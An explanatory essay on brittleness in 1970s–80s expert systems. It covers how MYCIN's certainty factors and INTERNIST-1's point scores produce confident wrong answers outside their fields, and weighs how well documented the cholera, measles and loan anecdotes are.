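# Brittleness in expert systems: confident wrong answers outside their field of competence

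## Rule-based expert systems and what "brittle" means

An expert system is a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in one field, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking that the parts of a computer order fit together. Most of the programs that made the term famous date from the 1970s and 1980s. They drew on a knowledge base, a store of facts and if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists. Inside their fields, some of these programs did as well as the specialists. Just outside those fields, they could give absurd answers with no sign that anything had changed. Researchers came to call this weakness brittleness, a word that implies a sudden break where a tougher material would bend. Weighing the evidence on whether performance really dropped that suddenly takes some knowledge of how such a program gets from a question to an answer.

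MYCIN is the usual example. Edward Shortliffe and a group of physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began work on it in 1972, to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. It had to judge which organisms were probably causing the illness and choose drugs against them, often before the laboratory had identified anything. The team stopped developing MYCIN's medical knowledge in 1978 and never tried the program on the wards, but its design shaped many later systems. In *Expert Systems*, a review of working projects, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) credited much of the success of such programs to their narrow focus.

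### How MYCIN reached an answer

MYCIN could represent only what its vocabulary covered. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the program as it stood in 1975, when it reasoned about ten types of object, including the patient, the cultures taken, the organisms grown from them and the drugs given. It described these objects with 65 "clinical parameters", such as the site of a culture or the shape of an organism. For most parameters, the program accepted only specified answers: yes or no, a number, or one item from a fixed list. The list of organism identities eventually held 120 names. Rules tied only 25 of those directly to evidence, and the program reached the others through tables or the patient's earlier cultures.

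The program's medical judgement was in its rules. It had about 200 of them in 1975 and more than twice as many in 1978. One of them reads, in English translation: if the organism stains gram-positive, is a coccus (a sphere) and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus. To apply the rule, the program only compared the organism's recorded values with those in the rule. The rule states an association without the reasons behind it.

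A consultation worked backwards from the decision to the facts. The program tried to apply a single "goal rule". If some organism required therapy, and the program had considered organisms that the cultures may have missed, it compiled a list of drugs and picked the best; otherwise, it reported that the patient needed no therapy. To test the first condition, the program looked for rules whose conclusions bore on it, and found one under which organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. Five more rules determined whether an organism was significant. One of them treated an organism from a normally sterile part of the body as probably significant. No rule inferred the site of a culture, so the program asked the physician for it. It tried every relevant rule in this way, condition by condition, and dropped a rule as soon as one of its conditions failed. The program normally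 tried to infer a missing fact from its rules before asking the physician, but it asked for laboratory results first and used its rules only if the physician did not have them.

The program controlled the resulting interview of some 50 or 60 questions. When an answer did not match any expected answer, the program searched its dictionary for a synonym and then tried to correct the spelling. If both failed, it printed a notice that it did not recognise the response, showed some sample answers and repeated the question. A physician could also type "unknown", and the program then reasoned without the rules that needed the missing fact.

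Physicians could not volunteer facts to MYCIN. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's retrospective chapter, counts this as a defect because doctors found it irritating. It also bears on brittleness, because a doctor might notice something odd about a patient for which the program had no parameter. The doctor could not enter it, and the advice would be the same as if the oddity did not exist.

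The system checked only whether an answer belonged to its vocabulary, and the team conceded that some medically impossible values still got through. They had assumed a cooperative user who knew medicine.

### The arithmetic of certainty

Few medical rules hold without exception, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each rule and each stored fact. A certainty factor is a number from -1 to 1, where 1 means the program treats a statement as known to be true, -1 means it treats the statement as disproved, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. Certainty factors are not probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the team first turned to probability theory but gradually abandoned a purely probabilistic interpretation, partly because a full calculation with probabilities and the costs of each outcome required more numbers than the infectious disease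 experts could supply.

The system recorded each fact from the physician with a certainty factor of 1 unless the physician entered a lower one. If a physician was only fairly sure of a fact but did not enter a number, the system treated it as certain.

When a rule applies, the program multiplies the lowest certainty factor among the rule's conditions by the rule's own factor. In Shortliffe's example, an organism's stain is certain (1.0), its rod shape has a factor of 0.8, and its need for oxygen has a factor of 0.6. A rule with these three conditions and a factor of 0.8 then supports the conclusion that the organism belongs to a family of gut bacteria at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

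Often several rules support the same conclusion. If one contributes x and another contributes y, both positive, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

In an ordinary case, the laboratory reports a gram-positive coccus growing in chains, and the physician enters all three findings without qualification. The streptococcus rule quoted above then gives 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. A second rule, made up for this example, links the site of the culture to streptococcus with a factor of 0.5. The physician is only fairly sure of the site and enters it at 0.8, so this rule gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Together the rules give 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82, whichever is applied first. The second rule closes four tenths of the gap between 0.7 and full certainty. MYCIN translates 0.7 into English as "suggestive" evidence and anything from 0.8 upwards as "strongly suggestive", so two middling pieces of evidence together count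 as strong evidence.

Evidence against a conclusion needs rules of its own. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) explains that MYCIN totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one from the other. With 0.3 against it, the streptococcus in the example would fall from 0.82 to 0.52. Without a contrary rule, further positive evidence can only raise confidence in a conclusion. Twenty-one rules that each contribute 0.2 bring a hypothesis to 0.99. MYCIN's builders knew this, and wrote that the method works only when few rules apply at once. They also admitted that the program could count the same evidence twice when two rules rested on related findings. They tried to correct for that by hand when writing the rules.

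A more basic gap is that nothing in the calculation measures whether the case is of a kind the rules were written to cover. Each factor expresses only support for one conclusion on the list, given the answers on file. If a laboratory isolates a gram-positive coccus that grows in chains but belongs to a genus missing from MYCIN's list, the three conditions match exactly as before, and the program concludes streptococcus at 0.7. The organism's unfamiliarity doesn't lower the factor, because 0.7 records how strongly a specialist once linked those three features to streptococcus among the bacteria then under consideration.

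MYCIN had one partial guard against cases outside its field, a threshold that made it ignore support of 0.2 or less. A condition at or below that level counted as false, and if the best candidate for a parameter did not exceed it, the program treated the value as unknown. A strange case that matched hardly any rules would thus tend to produce no identification. In *Major Lessons* the team explained that they had added the threshold to shorten consultations and to avoid covering for almost every disease, since a very sick patient shows a little evidence for most of them. They called the value arbitrary. Rule writers could also take the threshold into account. For example, two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.19, just too little to put it on the list of suspects. The threshold screens out weak evidence, but it does nothing about a case outside MYCIN's field that happens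 to match the rules well.

When the program concluded that no organism required therapy, its goal rule had it report to the physician that the patient needed none. This could mislead, because the program could give the same report for a healthy patient and for one whose illness no rule described.

According to David Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model*, MYCIN's arithmetic became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, and its lack of any measure of fit carried over to them.

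### How well MYCIN did inside its field

The program still gave good advice on the cases it was designed for. The best evidence is a blinded trial from 1979, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unacquainted with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The set had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case, and no more than three viral cases. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

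Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a uniform format. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator judged it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
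|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 2 in total |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The evaluators often disagreed with one another, which lowered everyone's score. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight evaluators had prescribed the same, and the other four wanted a second drug as well. The figures are better evidence that MYCIN equalled the specialists than that it surpassed them, and *Major Lessons* claims only that outside experts disagreed with the program no more often than with the Stanford faculty.

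Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation of their study. They defended the hand-picked sample because random or consecutive admissions might have been less varied and so a weaker test. For brittleness, it matters more that all ten patients had infectious meningitis, so every case fell within the area the team had written rules for. The summaries also came from physicians who already knew what sort of disease they were dealing with. The trial therefore measured the system's competence inside its field and provides no information about how it performs at the edge.

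### Brittleness, cliffs and graceful degradation

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the definition of brittleness that best fits this history. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. He traced both faults to a lack of the common sense that any ordinary person has. He put the word in quotation marks and explained it, so he evidently did not expect his audience to know it in this sense.

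A system can have one of the two faults without the other, as MYCIN shows. Its builders counted ease of extension among its strengths. They could add a rule without reprogramming anything else, and they extended the program from blood infections to meningitis this way. McCarthy objected that MYCIN's vocabulary limited what its rules could express. The vocabulary included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program also did not represent patients as objects it could compare, so modifying it to learn from its own cases would have been hard. The builders' experience partly supports him. For different kinds of problems, such as tasks that needed tight control over the order of steps, they gave up the MYCIN framework and started on a different design. They wrote that the formalism "loses strength when it is stretched outside the limits of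 its design".

Rule-based expert systems are hard to extend mostly because of the labour involved. R1, a program that checked and completed computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500, which Bobrow and colleagues estimate took more than 50 person-years. About half of the added rules extended the program to new types of machine or new parts of the task. Few organisations would commit that much labour to extending a system.

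The other fault, the failure to recognise limits, is more dangerous and is what most people now mean by brittleness. Here too MYCIN's record is mixed. Physicians identified Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium only after the program was finished, and McCarthy noted that MYCIN answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response", which clearly warns the user. But MYCIN gives no such warning when its vocabulary can express a case that its rules do not properly cover. McCarthy reported that it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a cholera patient.

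How much this matters depends on who is using the program. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some thought so, provided that someone kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable, because it contained no knowledge of its own limitations. McCarthy was not sure the second group was right. He suspected that programmers habitually assume their users are idiots, and he expected a physician to notice that a cholera patient needs more than an antibiotic. Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, wrote in *Expert Systems* that during a consultation the user can supply the common sense that the program lacks. In the same paper, a survey of possible uses in space stations, he argued that people whose lives depend on such systems need to know the scope and limits of each one, or have tools for finding them. Bobrow and colleagues observed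 that knowledge bases often do not state those limits.

Writers on expert systems also speak of a "knowledge cliff", a term of uncertain origin. It means that performance stays consistently high across the field of competence, the range of cases for which the designers wrote and tested the knowledge, and then drops abruptly at the boundary. The opposite is graceful degradation, an engineering term for equipment that loses function gradually as parts fail. In a reasoning program, answers would get gradually worse, and confidence would fall with them, as cases became less familiar. Human experts are the standard for comparison. Buchanan wrote that a novice with a good memory can give the textbook answer to a classic case, and that an expert should also be able to reason about a situation nobody has met before. A cardiologist faced with a skin disease would probably do worse than a dermatologist,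 say so, and refer the patient to one.

Describing brittleness as a cliff implies that a program's accuracy falls steeply over a short distance as cases become less familiar, and a single bad answer cannot establish that. Testing it requires scoring the program on a series of cases that run from familiar to foreign, ordered by some independent measure. Physicians ought to attempt the same series, because the outlying cases may be harder for everyone. The program's confidence must also stay high as its accuracy falls, with certainty factors on the wrong answers about as high as those on the right ones. And the output must give the user no warning, such as a refusal, a request for a different kind of information or a list of only weak candidates. A much-quoted blunder can meet the conditions on confidence and warning without showing how steeply accuracy drops. A program whose accuracy declines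 gradually while its confidence stays the same may be just as dangerous to rely on, but it does not fit the cliff description.

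## The famous absurd answers and how well they are documented

Writers on brittleness usually illustrate it with one of a few absurd answers. A medical program prescribes an antibiotic for cholera and ignores the loss of fluid that is killing the patient. A skin-disease program diagnoses a rusty car with measles. A lending program approves a loan to an 18-year-old who claims twenty years in the same job. These stories make the problem easy to grasp, but their value as evidence depends on who told them first, whether the program existed, and whether anyone entered the case and kept the result.

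### Two weeks of tetracycline

The cholera story is about MYCIN, a real program. In the lecture that defined brittleness, McCarthy described what happens when someone tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines. It recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy supposed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but he expected the patient to die of cholera long before the course ended.

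McCarthy was telling the cholera story by October 1983. A computer file from that month contains his *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (1983), written for a meeting in Brazil, and its cholera passage is almost identical to the one he published in 1984. Neither version includes a date for the consultation, a transcript or the name of the person at the keyboard. He used the present tense, as if anyone with access to MYCIN could get the same answer, but there does not seem to be a published account of anyone else trying.

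Somebody probably ran the cholera case through MYCIN. McCarthy worked at Stanford, where the MYCIN team was, and he tried the program at least once. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford colleague and one of the founders of expert systems, described that demonstration at a reunion of pioneers in the field, in a session transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). The details of the story, one drug for a set length of time, also resemble program output. But McCarthy reversed the organism's name in every version, writing "Cholerae Vibrio" instead of *Vibrio cholerae*, so he was probably not copying from a printout.

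MYCIN could run the case only if it had a name for the organism, since according to McCarthy it did not accept the names of new bacteria. If he was right about that and about the cholera advice, either cholera was on the program's list or its spelling correction changed what he typed to a name that was. The same applies to the intestines as the site of the infection. McCarthy did not discuss this.

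The words "nothing else" were true of all MYCIN's advice, because it only ever recommended drugs against infection. Leaving out other care does little damage with a blood infection, because the doctors are looking after the rest of the patient anyway. With cholera, the care that MYCIN leaves out is the urgent part. The program may even have given a reasonable answer to the only question it was built for, which antibiotic to use. McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN made no prognosis. Its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, and the doctors who supplied the rules had already considered the effects of the drugs. The program could not predict what would happen to a patient over the next two weeks, with or without the tetracycline.

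Later in the lecture he returned to cholera to illustrate a problem that interested him as a logician, which was how to represent simultaneous processes, such as a drug killing bacteria while the damaged intestine loses fluid. He may have picked the disease for that reason. If so, the report could still be true, but cholera would be a case chosen to make a point rather than a typical one.

McCarthy's own conclusion was mild. In replies to questions, included in another copy of the lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), he said that the physician using MYCIN is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether the program needed any of its own. He did not report a certainty factor, and the story's only indication of MYCIN's confidence is his word "cheerfully" for how it gave its advice.

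### The Chevrolet with measles

The measles story is probably fiction. Its earliest clearly dated version is one sentence in Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They imagined a skin-disease program given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its bodywork, and wrote that it "might decide" the car had measles. They were illustrating how ridiculous the mistakes of expert systems can look, and did not claim that any program had made this one. The joke may be slightly older, since *AI Magazine* had already published a description of Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense knowledge for computers by hand, in the winter of 1985–86.

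By 2006 the story had become much more specific. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) introduced the patient as a 1969 Chevrolet and printed a short dialogue. The program asks whether there are spots on the body, and the user says yes. It asks what colour they are, and the user says reddish-brown. It asks whether there are more spots on the trunk than elsewhere, the user says no, and the program announces that the patient has measles. In this version the car has a make and model year, the spots are the colour of rust, "trunk" is a pun as well as "body", and the program no longer qualifies its diagnosis with "might".

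Panton and her co-authors, including Lenat, worked at Cycorp, the company that carried on the Cyc project. They called the story an example of the brittleness "displayed by expert systems" and told it just after introducing MYCIN and DENDRAL, a real program for working out the structure of molecules, so a reader could easily take it for something that happened. They cited a 1990 book by Lenat and R. V. Guha. That might explain where the dialogue came from, but it is not independent confirmation, because Lenat also co-wrote the chapter.

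Lenat was still using the example in 2019. A slide in *The Promise and Limitations of AI* has the same three questions, followed by the conclusion that the patient has measles, now with a certainty of 92.71%. The slide's text does not mention a car. The two decimal places make the figure look like a program's output, but Lenat did not name a program, and neither the 1987 sentence nor the 2006 dialogue includes a number.

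### How three true answers add up to measles

A program like MYCIN could produce the dialogue, even if none ever did. The three rules in the table and their certainty factors are invented. The last column combines the certainty factors with MYCIN's formula, assuming the user enters each fact as certain.

| What the user reports | Invented rule | Belief in measles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| There are spots on the body | Spots on the body suggest measles (0.3) | 0.30 |
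| The spots are reddish-brown | Reddish-brown spots suggest measles (0.6) | 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.72 |
| There are no more spots on the trunk than elsewhere | An even spread of spots suggests measles (0.4) | 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.83 |

All three answers are true of the Chevrolet, and each one raises the program's confidence in measles. MYCIN's English wording for 0.83 is "strongly suggestive" evidence. A child with an even, reddish-brown rash would get the same figure. The program stores "body" and "trunk" only as labels for answers, so it makes no difference that the user means sheet metal and a luggage compartment.

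The result depends on how few questions the program asks, though. Suppose it also had two invented rules against measles, one for patients without a fever (0.5) and one for patients without a cough (0.4). If the car's owner answered no to both questions, the evidence against measles would come to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, leaving 0.83 − 0.7 = 0.13. MYCIN ignored support of 0.2 or less, so it would have dropped measles, even though the program would still contain nothing to indicate that the patient was a car. If the owner had typed "unknown" both times because the questions do not apply to a car, the belief would have stayed at 0.83.

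MYCIN also opened its consultations by asking for the patient's name, age and sex. A user could truthfully give a Chevrolet's age and perhaps a name, but not a sex. The story works partly because it leaves out such questions, which would make a user notice that something was wrong.

### The teenage borrower and the broken bicycle

Panton and colleagues told the loan story next to the measles one and credited it to the same book. In it, an expert system authorises a car loan for an applicant who gives his age as 18 and reports twenty years in the same job. They did not name a lender, a program or a year. To explain the mistake, they wrote that the system's rules "might" conclude that a person with 20 years' service is a very good credit risk, which suggests they were imagining the rules.

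Unlike the Chevrolet, the borrower is inside the program's field of competence, because a lending program is meant for car loan applications. The fault is in the data. Panton and colleagues suspected a typing error, perhaps in entering two years or 20 months. Almost any clerk would catch it, and so would one extra rule that compares the years in the job with the applicant's age. Such a rule is easy to add, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. Panton and colleagues gave a more worrying example of the same fault, also hypothetical, in which a transcriptionist swaps a patient's age and weight and the patient receives a dangerous dose.

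Lenat told a third story, this one about a real program, MYCIN. In an undated talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he said that MYCIN really only decides which of five kinds of meningitis a patient is most likely to have, and that if someone asks it to help treat a broken bicycle, it will report which kind the bicycle has. He mentioned the *AI Magazine* article in the talk, which therefore dates from 1986 or later, around the time the measles story appeared in print.

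The bicycle story cannot be literally true. MYCIN dealt with blood infections as well as meningitis, and a user could not ask it to treat a bicycle, because the program asked the questions and accepted only answers of the expected kind. To get a diagnosis of meningitis, the user would have had to make up symptoms or laboratory results. A user who replied "unknown" throughout would probably have left every organism below the threshold, and MYCIN would have reported that the patient needed no therapy, which is correct for a bicycle. Lenat was plainly joking. As in the joke about the car, somebody presents a vehicle to a medical program and gets a human disease back.

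### Answers that MYCIN rejected and answers that it misread

When given an unfamiliar name, such as that of the Legionnaires' bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" rather than producing an absurd answer. McCarthy called it "very stubborn about new bacteria" for that reason. A physician who saw the message knew at once that MYCIN could not handle the organism.

The demonstration that Feigenbaum remembered ended in a similar way. According to the Computer History Museum transcript, McCarthy typed "Did the patient die?", and the program could do nothing with the question because it contained no knowledge of death. Feigenbaum told this story to show what happens at the edge of a program's knowledge, where he said a program should roll gently down a slope instead of falling off a cliff. He was recalling the event some forty years later. Even if his memory is accurate, the incident is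 a poor example of the dangerous kind of brittleness, because the program visibly got stuck and nobody watching would have come away with a false belief about the patient.

A program with a closed vocabulary can still be misled by answers on its list. It can check that "reddish-brown" is a colour and that 20 is a possible number of years in a job. But it cannot tell from the word alone that the reddish-brown spots are rust, and it will not detect that 20 years is impossible for this applicant unless it also compares the figure with his age. Lenat's talk has a more ordinary example, a rule under which the program accepts whatever a patient tells the doctor in the first interview. The rule works well until the doctor asks about insanity in the family and the patient lies. The program then accepts the lie because it is a valid entry.

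If McCarthy's account is right, the cholera case also belongs with the accepted answers, although MYCIN did not misread the word. It had the right organism and a drug that would presumably work, but it could not represent the fact that the drug is a minor part of treating cholera.

MYCIN could reject an organism's name and still misidentify the organism later in the consultation. Suppose a laboratory around 1980 has grown the Legionnaires' bacterium from a patient. The physician types its name, and MYCIN rejects it. She then types "unknown" and truthfully answers that the organism is a rod and gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory stain. As with any organism missing from its list, MYCIN's rules could match this description to a listed organism, and the earlier rejection would not lower the certainty factor. The physician was clearly warned once, but the final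 advice may look like any other.

Designers can make a program reject some of these cases by changing the questions it asks. A skin program that began by asking for the patient's species, and accepted only "human", would have rejected the Chevrolet. But designers add such a question only if they anticipate that someone might enter a car as the patient.

### How often it happened, and whether anyone came to harm

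Examples like these can't show how common absurd answers were, however many are collected. To estimate how often MYCIN went wrong outside its field, someone would have to know how many such cases people entered and how many of them got bad advice, and none of these stories gives those counts. McCarthy described one disease that drew incomplete advice and one group of organisms that the program refused. If the cholera report is accurate, that single case refutes any claim that MYCIN always gave a warning at its limits. The measles dialogue makes a similar point even without an actual run, because the absurd answer follows from the way such a program combines evidence.

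The people who told the stories also had reasons to look for striking failures. McCarthy had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, and Lenat was building a knowledge base that he hoped would cure brittleness. Feigenbaum had partly opposite interests, because he had helped build expert systems and was involved with companies that sold them. Yet in 1987 he and Lenat wrote that such programs perform at a high level up to the limit of their knowledge and then "fall off precipitously", an admission that carries more weight from a builder than from a critic.

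Lenat and Feigenbaum did not measure how performance falls outside a program's field, however. They had figures for their claim that specific knowledge makes programs competent. On one problem, adding chemical knowledge to DENDRAL in stages cut the number of possible molecular structures from nearly 43 million to one. They conceded that they had less hard evidence for their claim that programs also need broad knowledge to cope with unexpected situations, and what they described came mainly from research on language understanding and machine learning. Testing the fall in performance would require trying an expert system on cases increasingly far from its field, which they did not do.

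MYCIN's advice on cholera almost certainly harmed nobody. McCarthy noted that the program had not gone into production use, and a National Academies volume on space stations called it a classic that was "not actively used". The skin program and the lending program have no known users. Commercial systems are more likely to have caused harm. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that thousands of them had appeared over the previous decade in engineering, finance and other fields.

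Some of the systems that reached patients received their data in a way that kept out most strange cases. At the 2018 reunion, Feigenbaum described a program for interpreting breathing tests that he had helped build in 1976 with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's reasoning machinery without its medical knowledge. He and his wife, Penny Nii, wrote the rules by going through a lung specialist's case files. The program's answers were still "pretty lousy" after 100 cases and good after about 200, and the couple stopped at roughly 400 rules. The hospital licensed the rules in 1979 to a manufacturer of the machines that measure breathing. In 1996 Feigenbaum had trouble breathing, went to a clinic in the Pentagon, and saw his own program's report coming out of the printer. Since the machine took the measurements itself, the program could not have received data about a Chevrolet by mistake, but it could have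 received data from a patient with a disease that the specialist's files did not contain. Feigenbaum did not say how often its reports were wrong.

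## INTERNIST-1 and QMR on patients with several diseases

The University of Pittsburgh team that built INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program, published a count of its mistakes. MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection, whereas INTERNIST-1 attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine, in patients who might have several diseases at once. Jack Myers, a physician with a national reputation as a diagnostician, started the project in the early 1970s with Harry Pople, a computer scientist. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student.

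A program that covers more diseases will meet fewer patients outside its field, but its limits are harder to notice. A rusty car is obviously outside the field of a program that diagnoses skin diseases. INTERNIST-1 covered hundreds of diseases, and a physician who did not yet know what the patient had could not tell when the disease was one the program lacked.

The team's first version traced chains of causes from a patient's findings back to possible diseases. Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, remembered it as very slow and prone to loops it could not escape. According to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and its search for a single unifying explanation did not converge when the patient had two diseases or one unrelated symptom. After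 about a year, the team replaced it with a much simpler program that added up points.

### Disease profiles and the point scales

The program's knowledge consisted mainly of disease profiles, each listing the findings (symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and risk factors) that physicians have reported in patients with one disease. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) wrote in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that 15 person-years of work had produced more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings.

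Each finding in a profile has two ratings. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a physician suspect the disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The two can differ widely. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0, because most patients with the disease have a fever but so do patients with many other diseases.

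Each finding has a third rating, import, which does not depend on the disease. It measures, from 1 to 5, how much the finding needs an explanation in any patient. Myers gave loss of appetite as an example of a 1 and a massively enlarged spleen as a 5. All three ratings are judgements, because the medical literature rarely contained exact figures.

To score a disease, the program converted the ratings into points on scales that rise steeply:

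| Rating | Finding present and in the profile (by evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but known to be absent (by frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (by import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease also earned a bonus if the knowledge base linked it to one the program had already diagnosed. The bonus was 20 points multiplied by a rating of how often the two diseases occur together. This favored related diseases over unrelated ones, as good clinicians do.

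Unlike MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 subtracted points from a disease for findings it did not explain, so a disease scored badly when many of the patient's findings were missing from its profile. But Myers observed that if the team had accidentally left a finding out of a profile, the program treated the disease as one that never causes it, and counted the finding against that disease even when it was the correct diagnosis.

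### From scores to conclusions

The physician began a session by entering the findings the patient had and those known to be absent. The program put every disease that could explain at least one of the patient's findings on a master list, scored and sorted them, and set aside those that scored far below the top disease.

It then had to work out which diseases were rivals. A patient with heart failure may also have a brain tumour, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The program treated two diseases as rivals if the findings that one left unexplained were a subset of those the other left unexplained. In that case, assuming both diseases explains no more than assuming one of them. If each disease explains something that the other does not, the patient may have both.

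The leading disease and its competitors formed the current problem. If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program concluded that the patient had it. If it had no competitors, the program reached that conclusion immediately. Miller and his co-authors chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

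Otherwise the program asked questions. If the leading disease was 46 to 89 points ahead, the program asked about findings specific to that disease. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings common in those diseases, so that negative answers might eliminate some. If two to four were that close, it asked whatever would best separate them. It asked all the useful questions about history and physical examination before requesting laboratory results.

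After each conclusion, the program removed every finding that the new diagnosis explained and started again with the rest. It stopped when only findings with an import of 1 or 2 remained. If it ran out of useful questions while several diagnoses still had close scores, it deferred the decision and listed them in order of score, with a note that it could not choose. But if the leading diagnosis was close to the 90-point margin when the questions ran out, the program concluded it anyway.

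### A patient with hepatitis and pneumonia

Suppose a patient has both alcoholic hepatitis and bacterial pneumonia. In the table, alcoholic hepatitis gains points according to the evoking strengths in its published profile. The imports are invented, as are the ratings for viral hepatitis and pneumonia, but they use the published point scales. For simplicity, the example assumes that the physician has not ruled out any finding.

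| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Viral hepatitis | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | +10 | −6 | −6 |
| Jaundice | +4 | +10 | −20 |
| Raised liver enzyme in the blood | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Tenderness over the liver | +10 | +4 | −10 |
| Fever | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Rust-coloured sputum | −10 | −10 | +20 |
| Shadow on the chest X-ray | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| Score | 5 | −11 | −2 |

Pneumonia is in second place, but it does not compete with alcoholic hepatitis, because each disease explains findings that the other does not. Viral hepatitis does compete, because it explains nothing that alcoholic hepatitis does not. Both leave the sputum and the shadow unexplained, and viral hepatitis also leaves the alcoholism unexplained. Alcoholic hepatitis leads viral hepatitis by 16 points, so the program asks questions to distinguish between them.

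The physician reports spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, and later a liver biopsy that shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells. In the published profile these findings are worth 10 and 20 points, which raises the score for alcoholic hepatitis to 35. If the findings have imports of 3 and 5 and viral hepatitis explains neither, the score for viral hepatitis falls by 50 to −61. Alcoholic hepatitis then leads by 96 points, and the program concludes that the patient has it.

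The program then removes the seven findings that alcoholic hepatitis explains, including the fever. Only the sputum and the shadow are left, and pneumonia scores 40 instead of the 44 it would have scored with the fever. Since pneumonia explains both remaining findings, every other disease that explains either of them competes with it, and the program keeps asking questions until pneumonia is far enough ahead.

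This simple method handled two diseases. The findings of the second illness did not confuse the diagnosis of the first, because they counted equally against both kinds of hepatitis. Either disease could have caused the fever, but the program assigned it to whichever one it concluded first, so the fever no longer counted as evidence for the other. That was harmless here but could lead to errors in other cases.

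### Where the method breaks

INTERNIST-1's most serious weakness with respect to brittleness was that it judged the leading disease only by its lead over the nearest competitor, however low its score. Suppose the leading disease explains one finding weakly (4 points) and leaves two findings of import 3 unexplained (−20 in total), and the patient lacks a sign that most people with the disease have (−15). Its score is −31. If no other disease on the list explains that one finding, the disease has no competitor, and INTERNIST-1 concludes it without asking a question. INTERNIST-1 had no minimum score, whereas MYCIN ignored support of 0.2 or less.

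INTERNIST-1's builders had a good reason for judging diseases against each other. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) cites a test by Sherman on 35 cases of birth defects. Sherman compared INTERNIST-1's method with that of the Present Illness Program, from MIT and Tufts, which accepted a disease when its score passed a fixed threshold. Both methods used the same knowledge base. INTERNIST-1's method found the right syndrome in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in the other. The threshold method found it in 30 and named a wrong syndrome in two. Patients with birth defects often lack some of the expected signs, so the right syndrome could have a modest score and still be well above the others. The differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

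However, the program could not have found 34 syndromes unless all of them were in its knowledge base. The margin measures how much better one listed disease fits than the next. That is nearly all a diagnostician needs when the list is complete, but if the patient's disease is missing, a wrong disease can still fit much better than the others.

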